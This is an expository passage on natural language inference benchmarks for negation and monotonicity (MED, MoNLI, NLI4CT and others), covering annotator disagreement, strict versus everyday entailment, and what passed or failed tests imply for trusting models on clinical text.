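A test that allows only one label for each sentence with a word like "no" would be unfair if readers differ over how to interpret such sentences. Choi (2026), in *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?*, looked for this disagreement in 3,113 pairs from SNLI and MultiNLI, each labelled by 100 people for an earlier dataset, ChaosNLI. A program searched the hypotheses for words that create downward or non-monotone contexts and found them in 555.

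People disagreed somewhat more about these 555 hypotheses. When one of them and one of the others were picked at random, the one containing such a word was 28 percentage points more likely to have the greater disagreement. But the kinds of context a hypothesis contained explained less than 4% of the variation in disagreement between pairs. The program also made mistakes, such as treating "little" in "little children" as a downward operator. About one in nine of the hypotheses it marked contained none of the words it was meant to find. Choi calculated that errors at the measured rates could account for most of the difference if they happened to fall on the wrong pairs.

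ChaosNLI includes only pairs on which just three of the original five annotators had agreed, so it leaves out the clearest cases. Choi (2026), in *Selection Shapes the Boundary*, repeated the analysis without this restriction on nearly 30,000 pairs from the development sets. Choi had predicted that annotators would disagree more about hypotheses with downward or non-monotone words, but they agreed very slightly more. In MultiNLI's matched genres, such hypotheses made up 35% of the pairs with unanimous labels and 30% of those with no majority. All the differences were smaller than the minimum Choi had decided in advance would matter. Choi recorded the prediction only in a private log, so outsiders can't confirm when it was made, but a failed prediction gives little reason for suspicion.

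Downward operators therefore don't seem to make annotators disagree more about ordinary NLI labels. This doesn't show that people would do well on MED, because Yanaka and colleagues found that very few pairs in MultiNLI are downward inferences. Annotators can therefore usually label a sentence containing "no" without working out which replacements the word allows.

Linguists disagree about the direction of some words. Choi checked 200 hypotheses by hand and disagreed with the program's label in 25 cases, about ten of which involved disputed words such as "only" and "many". MED's list of determiners gives "many" as upward, while Choi's program treats it as non-monotone. A test that depends on such a word may penalise a model for an answer that some linguists would accept. Tests limited to "no" and "not", such as MoNLI, avoid this problem.

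### Strict logic and everyday reading

A test can label its items consistently but define entailment differently from how ordinary readers would. Lecture slides from the University of Washington define entailment by what people would infer is "most likely true", given common background knowledge. MED has a stricter standard, which requires the hypothesis to be true in every situation that fits the premise. In *Reverse-engineering NLI*, Blanck, Noble and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) distinguish three possible readings of the standard NLI labels and argue that researchers often mischaracterise the task's logical properties.

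People's judgements differ from strict logic when a sentence suggests more than it literally means. Few people would infer "I saw a dog or a small cat with green eyes" from "I saw a dog", although the inference is valid, because the longer sentence suggests that the speaker is unsure which animal they saw. Similarly, listeners often take "some" to mean "some but not all", an effect that van Tiel, Pankratz and colleagues (2019) discuss.

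The table compares each pair's strict label with how a reader might judge the pair in conversation. The conversational judgments are plausible readings, not experimental results.

| Premise | Hypothesis | Strict label | Possible everyday judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some dogs ran quickly | Some dogs ran | entailment | Doubtful if "some" means "not all", since all the dogs may have run |
| Few of the books had typical or marginal readers | Few of the books had typical readers | entailment | Doubtful if "few" implies "at least one", since all the readers may have been marginal |
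| You don't like love stories and sad endings | You don't like love stories | non-entailment | Entailment, if the premise lists two things you dislike |
| The children are not holding plants | The children are not holding flowers | entailment | Entailment |

These readings weaken some of the evidence from MED. BERT's failure on upward pairs with "or" could reflect the oddness of adding "or danced" to "Every man sang", as well as a preference for shorter hypotheses. Its identical answers for "few" and "a few" would both be defensible if "few" implies "at least one".

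MoNLI's sentences have no comparable reading that would justify BERT's errors. Nobody who says that children are holding no plants means that the children might be holding flowers. The two sentences in each pair also differ by only one noun, so neither sounds odder or more roundabout than the other. This makes MoNLI a fairer test of whether a model has the rule than the parts of MED that use "or" and "few".

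Researchers can reduce uncertainty about which standard of entailment a prompted model is using by putting MED's definition in the prompt. If the model still takes "some" to imply "not all", it has failed to follow that definition.

### Do old failures count against new models?

A suite built from one model's mistakes, like Naik and colleagues', may miss the weaknesses of later models altogether. MED and MoNLI don't depend on a particular model's errors, because they were built from a rule of inference. HANS was built from predictions about which shortcuts models would learn.

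Samuel Bowman, who helped create SNLI, MultiNLI and GLUE, raised a different objection in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2022). He argued that researchers, partly in reaction to hype, often describe language technology as weaker than it is, in part by citing failures of outdated systems as if they applied to current ones. In 2017, for example, Jia and Liang added distracting sentences to passages in a reading test, and the scores of existing systems fell sharply. Later papers still cited this as a weakness of language models in general, although newer models did much better on the same test.

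Bowman worried partly that if researchers understate what systems can do, they will lose credibility when they warn about harms, and society will have less reason to prepare for more powerful systems. His argument applies to HANS. BERT got only 16% of the difficult overlap pairs right in 2019, but GPT-4 got 100% of such pairs right in the 2024 study by Yuan and colleagues. Citing the older figure as evidence about today's language models therefore understates what they can do.

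One answer is that a weakness found in an older model can persist in a stronger one. In the same study, an irrelevant negated clause lowered GPT-4's score about as much as it had lowered BERT's. The only way to find out whether a weakness remains is to run the test again. Researchers who do so should report which model they tested, when they tested it and whether it could reason before answering.

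Some of the older experiments also support a conclusion about benchmarks that holds however good current models are. The 100 copies of BERT still show that a benchmark score can fail to distinguish models that generalise differently, even though BERT is no longer considered a strong model.

Testing only current models would not prevent underclaiming either, because a doubtful label can make a new model look weak. In the 2026 study by Hasan and colleagues, debatable answers to some negated questions had this effect on Claude Opus 4.7.

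## What do the failures imply for trusting a model?

A model's accuracy depends on which sentences it judges. After training on SNLI, BERT got 94.4% of the MoNLI sentence pairs without negation right, but only 2.2% of the negated ones. If *p* is the share of negated pairs among those BERT has to judge, its expected accuracy is 94.4 − 92.2*p* percent. The table compares BERT with a hypothetical model that gets 90% of both kinds right.

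| Share of negated pairs | BERT | Imaginary model |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 93.5 | 90.0 |
| 5% | 89.8 | 90.0 |
| 30% | 66.7 | 90.0 |
| 50% | 48.3 | 90.0 |

On a benchmark where 1% of the pairs are negated, BERT scores 3.5 points higher than the other model. But the other model is the better choice for texts in which more than about 5% of the pairs are negated. To work this out, users need to know each model's accuracy on each type of sentence and how often each type occurs in their own texts, and a benchmark average doesn't provide either.

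Some texts depend heavily on negation. Radiologists, for instance, write "No evidence of aortic dissection" to rule out a dangerous condition. *Reducing Annotation Costs Using Knowledge Distillation for Label‑Efficient Negation Detection* warns that clinicians may lose trust in a system that highlights medical terms if up to 40% of the highlights are false alarms.

The calculation assumes that neither accuracy would change on the new texts. MoNLI's sentences are photo captions with one noun changed, and negated sentences in a medical report could be easier or harder.

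### Why repetition and averaging don't help

Taking the majority of three answers from a model favours whichever answer it gives most often, even if that answer is wrong. If a model had a 93.5% chance of being right on every pair, and its errors were independent, voting would raise its accuracy to 98.8%. But BERT's errors are concentrated in the negated pairs. If it had an independent 2.2% chance of being right each time it judged such a pair, voting would lower its accuracy there to about 0.1%.

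Averaging over many documents has the same problem. Suppose 80% of the negated hypotheses in a collection follow from their premises, and BERT swaps each of the two labels for the other at the same rate. BERT would then label about 21% as following. A larger collection would make this estimate more stable, but no closer to 80%.

Recent models also tend to fail repeatedly on the same items. *PhysicianBench* (2026) tests whether models can carry out clinical tasks in electronic health records. GPT-5.5 completed 46.3% of the tasks in a single run and 28.0% in all three runs. The second figure would be only about 10% if every task had the same 46.3% chance of success in each run, so the model's successes and failures were concentrated in different tasks.

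### Inference on clinical trial reports

Clinical trial reports contain many negations and quantities. If a trial admits only patients who have had no chemotherapy, then those patients have had no cyclophosphamide, which is a kind of chemotherapy. A model that treats every context as upward monotone would miss this inference.

*NLI4CT* (Jullien, Valentino and colleagues, 2023) introduces an NLI dataset built from 1,000 reports of breast cancer trials. Four experts, one of whom did most of the work, wrote true statements about parts of the reports and then rewrote each one to make it false. They kept the style and length similar to avoid the kind of clues that crowdworkers had left in SNLI. The dataset has 2,400 statements, each labelled entailment or contradiction.

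The team measured performance with the F1 score, which penalises both false alarms and misses. A perfect model scores 1, and guessing between two equally common labels gives about 0.5. The best baseline model scored about 0.63 (the paper gives both 0.627 and 0.644). Three volunteers who relabelled 100 of the statements agreed with the official labels 85% of the time.

In a public contest in 2023, the best system reached 0.856, close to the volunteers' level. For the next contest, described in *SemEval-2024 Task 2*, Jullien, Valentino and Freitas (2024) added 5,000 altered versions of the 500 test statements. They used ChatGPT to make most of the alterations and had people correct the results. One original statement, labelled entailment, was "The primary trial intervention protocol lasts a total of 14 days." Replacing "a total of 14 days" with "2 weeks" preserves the meaning, while replacing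 it with "a total of 3 hours" makes the statement false. A further 1,500 versions added a medical definition, as Naik and colleagues had done with tautologies.

The contest had two new measures:

- Faithfulness uses alterations that change the correct label. Among the statements whose originals the model judged correctly, it is the share for which the model changes its answer.
- Consistency uses alterations that preserve the correct label. It is the share for which the model keeps its answer, whether or not that answer is right.

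A model that always gives the same answer has perfect consistency and zero faithfulness, so neither measure alone is enough. The table shows seven of the 25 systems from 2024, with F1 scores for the original statements.

| Team and main model | F1 | Faithfulness | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| FZI-WIM, Mixtral | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| Edinburgh, GPT-4 | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| NYCU, SOLAR | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
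| IITK, Gemini Pro | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| Saama, Gemini Pro and Mistral | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| TLDR, SciFive and DeBERTa | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Concordia, BART | 0.66 | 0.03 | 0.39 |

The last three systems have the same F1 score, but their faithfulness ranges from 0.59 to 0.03. Concordia's system almost never changed a correct answer when the statement became false, yet it changed its answer to 61% of the statements whose label stayed the same. Answering "entailment" to nearly every altered statement could produce both results.

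Across all 25 systems, those with higher F1 scores tended to have higher faithfulness (a rank correlation of 0.62) and consistency (0.8). Among the ten best, the correlations fell to 0.32 and −0.12. Jullien and colleagues describe this as an inversion, but with only ten systems, neither figure is clearly different from zero. F1 could separate weak systems from strong ones but was little use for choosing among the strongest.

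They also argue that the best F1 score, 0.80, shows that current systems fall far short of what clinics need. That may be true, but the volunteers' 85% agreement suggests that some of the remaining errors come from debatable labels.

Majority voting barely helped in *FZI-WIM at SemEval-2024 Task 2* (Liu and Thoma, 2024). The system reasoned through each statement several times and took the majority answer, which raised F1 by 1.3 points out of 100 over a single attempt, and faithfulness and consistency by less than one point each.

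Rewording was a common difficulty. In *UniBuc at SemEval-2024 Task 2*, Micluța-Câmpeanu, Creangă and colleagues (2024) found that another system from the contest, with a consistency of 0.72, tended to rely on simple heuristics, especially when an alteration left the meaning unchanged.

### Newer models on clinical text

*Dissecting Clinical Reasoning in Language Models* (Jullien, Valentino and colleagues, July 2025) scored models on the original NLI4CT test by type of reasoning. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.64 when it answered directly and 0.80 when prompted to reason step by step. Multi-step calculations were the hardest type for the models overall. The prompt also affected which mistakes GPT-4o-mini made. Asking it to criticise its own answer made it miss fewer cases but raise more false alarms, and asking it to translate the problem into symbols did the reverse.

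A month later, Jullien, Valentino and Freitas (2025), in *The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation*, reported much lower scores on four new clinical tasks. They tested six models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on ten examples per task, with ten answers to each example. Mean accuracy was 25%, although on average 87% of a model's answers to an example agreed with one another. The models scored 92% on direct questions about the facts involved, such as whether a dose of metformin is dangerous for someone with severe kidney disease. They concluded that the models had the knowledge but could not reliably apply it.

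Wrong labels could also explain some of the failures. In one example, 40% of wounds healed within 14 days of treatment with a drug, and the hypothesis is that the drug speeds up healing. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell whether it does, so the pair is neutral by the paper's own definition. The analysis treats "neutral" as the right answer, but the template for this task gives the label as "contradiction". If the scoring followed the template, it counted correct "neutral" answers as errors. The finding about agreement is more secure because it doesn't depend on the labels. It means that these models would usually give the same answer if asked again, whether or not it was right.

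In 2026, models still did worse on some types of question than their averages suggest. *Compositional Reasoning Depth Predicts Clinical AI Failure* (2026) reports that the odds of a correct answer about a patient's record fell with each extra step of inference, by 42% for GPT-4o and 20% for GPT-5.4. A model that got 90% of one-step questions right would get 82% of four-step questions right if its odds fell by 20% per step, and 64% if they fell by 42%. Extra reasoning did not significantly reduce the decline. The paper takes this as a sign of a qualitative gap in the models' ability, but the study may have been too small to detect a benefit.

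*CliniCARE-Bench* (2026) gives separate scores for questions about patient records where the answer is "yes", where it is "no", and where the evidence is lacking or ambiguous. All 16 systems scored lower on "no" than on "yes". GPT-5.5 had the highest score on "yes" (0.81) but scored only 0.56 where evidence was lacking or ambiguous. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.76 on "yes" and 0.67 where evidence was lacking or ambiguous. A hospital that mainly worries about unsupported conclusions might therefore prefer Opus 5, although GPT-5.5 is better at confirming what the record contains.

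### What a failed test justifies

If a model fails a sound test, its users should check its answers before relying on them for that type of inference. BERT's 2.2% accuracy on MoNLI is a good reason to check its judgments about negated sentences.

BERT could apparently identify the more general noun in most pairs, so the result does not show that it understands nothing. Knowing exactly how a model fails can also make it more useful. BERT's errors were so regular that a program could reverse its answer whenever "not" appeared and get 97.8% of the negated pairs right. This trick would be risky outside MoNLI, because "not" in other text may apply to another part of the sentence or cancel out another reversal.

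One failure also does not predict failure at unrelated tasks. D'Amour and colleagues found that scores on most pairs of stress tests were only weakly correlated, even among models trained in nearly the same way. And a failure by one model is weak evidence about its successors, as Bowman's argument about underclaiming implies.

A check on a model's output must not have the same weakness it is meant to catch. *Faithful by Design* (2026) used NLI scores to check whether summaries of clinical trials followed from the trial records. The best of its three measures had a correlation of only 0.30 with human ratings of 51 summaries. With so few summaries, the true correlation could be anywhere from almost zero to about 0.5. The paper notes that a sentence describing how a drug works might get a high entailment score even if the record doesn't mention the mechanism, because nothing in the record contradicts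 it.

Searching for contrary evidence can fail too. In *Negation is Not Semantic*, Sahoo, Sasidharan and Gagan N. (2026) found that search methods that match text by meaning hardly ever ranked contradicting medical evidence near the top. These methods represented negated and plain statements in nearly the same way.

### What a passed test justifies

Passing a test supports using a model on the patterns that the test contains. For example, in *Evidence Use and Identifier-Conditioned Prior Knowledge in Large Language Model Classification*, Windisch, Koechli and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.5 the abstracts of 250 cancer trials and asked whether each trial had met its main goal. They then edited the abstracts to reverse the reported result. The models got 96% to 97% of the originals right and 96% to 99% of the edited versions.

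A model that relied on its memory of the real trials would have failed on the edited versions. Memory or other clues did have some influence. Given only a paper's DOI, a code that identifies it, the models were right 63% to 67% of the time, compared with 58% for always answering "positive". Adding the real DOI to an edited abstract lowered Claude's accuracy by about one percentage point and hardly affected GPT-5.2.

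This is strong evidence that the models can read a plainly stated result, including a negative one, but it doesn't show that they can work out whether a patient meets a list of exclusion criteria. The test also doesn't cover more complicated reports, because all the trials had two groups and a single main goal.

People often generalise further than this. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 judgments from people who saw how a model had answered one question and then predicted how it would do on another. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than weaker ones on the questions people chose to give them, because people were overconfident in the stronger models.

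They illustrate the problem with two imaginary models, one that can do only arithmetic and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not ordinary calculus. Someone who sees the second model solve a hard problem may trust it with all three subjects. If they ask it equal numbers of questions on each, a third of its answers will be wrong. The weaker model makes no mistakes if people use it only for arithmetic. It would be a similar mistake to trust a model with "not" in a long contract because it handled "not" in a short sentence.

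### Practices that make the failures visible

Separate scores for plain and negated sentences would have revealed BERT's problem. But if only 1% of a test's 10,000 pairs are negated, the score for negation rests on 100 pairs. If a model gets 90 of them right, the margin of error is about six points either way, which is small enough to detect a collapse in accuracy but too large to choose between two good models. Tests therefore need extra examples of rare sentence types.

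Such scores are also hard to compare between benchmarks. AL Jallad and colleagues found no agreed list of phenomena and no common names for them. GLUE's diagnostic set has four broad categories and puts monotonicity under "logic", while its Chinese counterpart has nine and makes monotonicity a separate category. AL Jallad and colleagues propose an international standard like those used in industry.

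Paired examples show whether a model responds to a change in meaning and ignores a change in wording, but someone has to confirm which kind of change each pair contains. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) rewrote medical cases in a different tone or with a different gender, and had clinicians judge both versions. The clinicians' majority verdict changed in roughly 9% to 27% of cases, depending on the rewrite. Even with these cases removed, colourful language lowered a Qwen model's accuracy from 78.5% to 67.1% in one comparison, a drop that is hard to attribute to a change in meaning.

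*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) turned this kind of testing into a general method called CheckList, borrowed from software engineering. Testers draw up a grid whose rows are abilities, such as handling negation, and whose columns are three types of test: simple examples with known answers, changes that should not affect the answer, and changes that should move it in a known direction. In one trial, people using CheckList wrote twice as many tests as people without it and found almost three times as many faults. This is good evidence that the method helps testers find faults, but not that a model is reliable once it passes their tests.

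Models from the same training procedure can generalise differently, so developers should test several training runs, or at least the exact copy they intend to release. Users of a commercial model can't retrain it, but they can vary the prompt. In the 2024 contest, two systems built on Gemini Pro differed by 0.24 in faithfulness. Jullien and colleagues attribute this to prompting, although one of the systems also used Mistral and extra training. GPT-4o-mini's rise from 0.64 to 0.80 is clearer evidence of the prompt's effect, because only the prompt changed. A test result applies to a model together with its prompt, and users should repeat the test if either changes.

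Keeping test items secret prevents a model from memorising them, but it can still learn the type of test. The organisers of the 2024 contest kept the details of their alterations secret until testing ended, but several teams guessed what kinds of change to expect and trained on similar ones. Systems with extra training data had faithfulness scores 0.13 higher on average, though the organisers warned that such systems might not cope with other kinds of change.

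Another option is to generate new items. *Not What You Meant* (2026) tests whether models follow a stated interpretation of negation, using artificial problems that its authors can replace as models improve. They acknowledge that artificial problems are less realistic. The wording of the instructions also matters, because a missing entry in a medical record can mean either "no" or "unknown". NLI4CT sometimes treats missing evidence as a contradiction, which a model may not expect unless the prompt explains it.

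*CT Open* (2026) avoids artificial text through a regularly updated platform where models predict the outcomes of real clinical trials. It uses GPT-5 to check whether documents found online report a trial's results, so its defence against contamination depends partly on how well another language model reads. It also tests prediction rather than inference from a given text. Someone who wants to know whether a model can apply exclusion criteria would learn more by testing it on their own private documents, with enough negated sentences to score separately.
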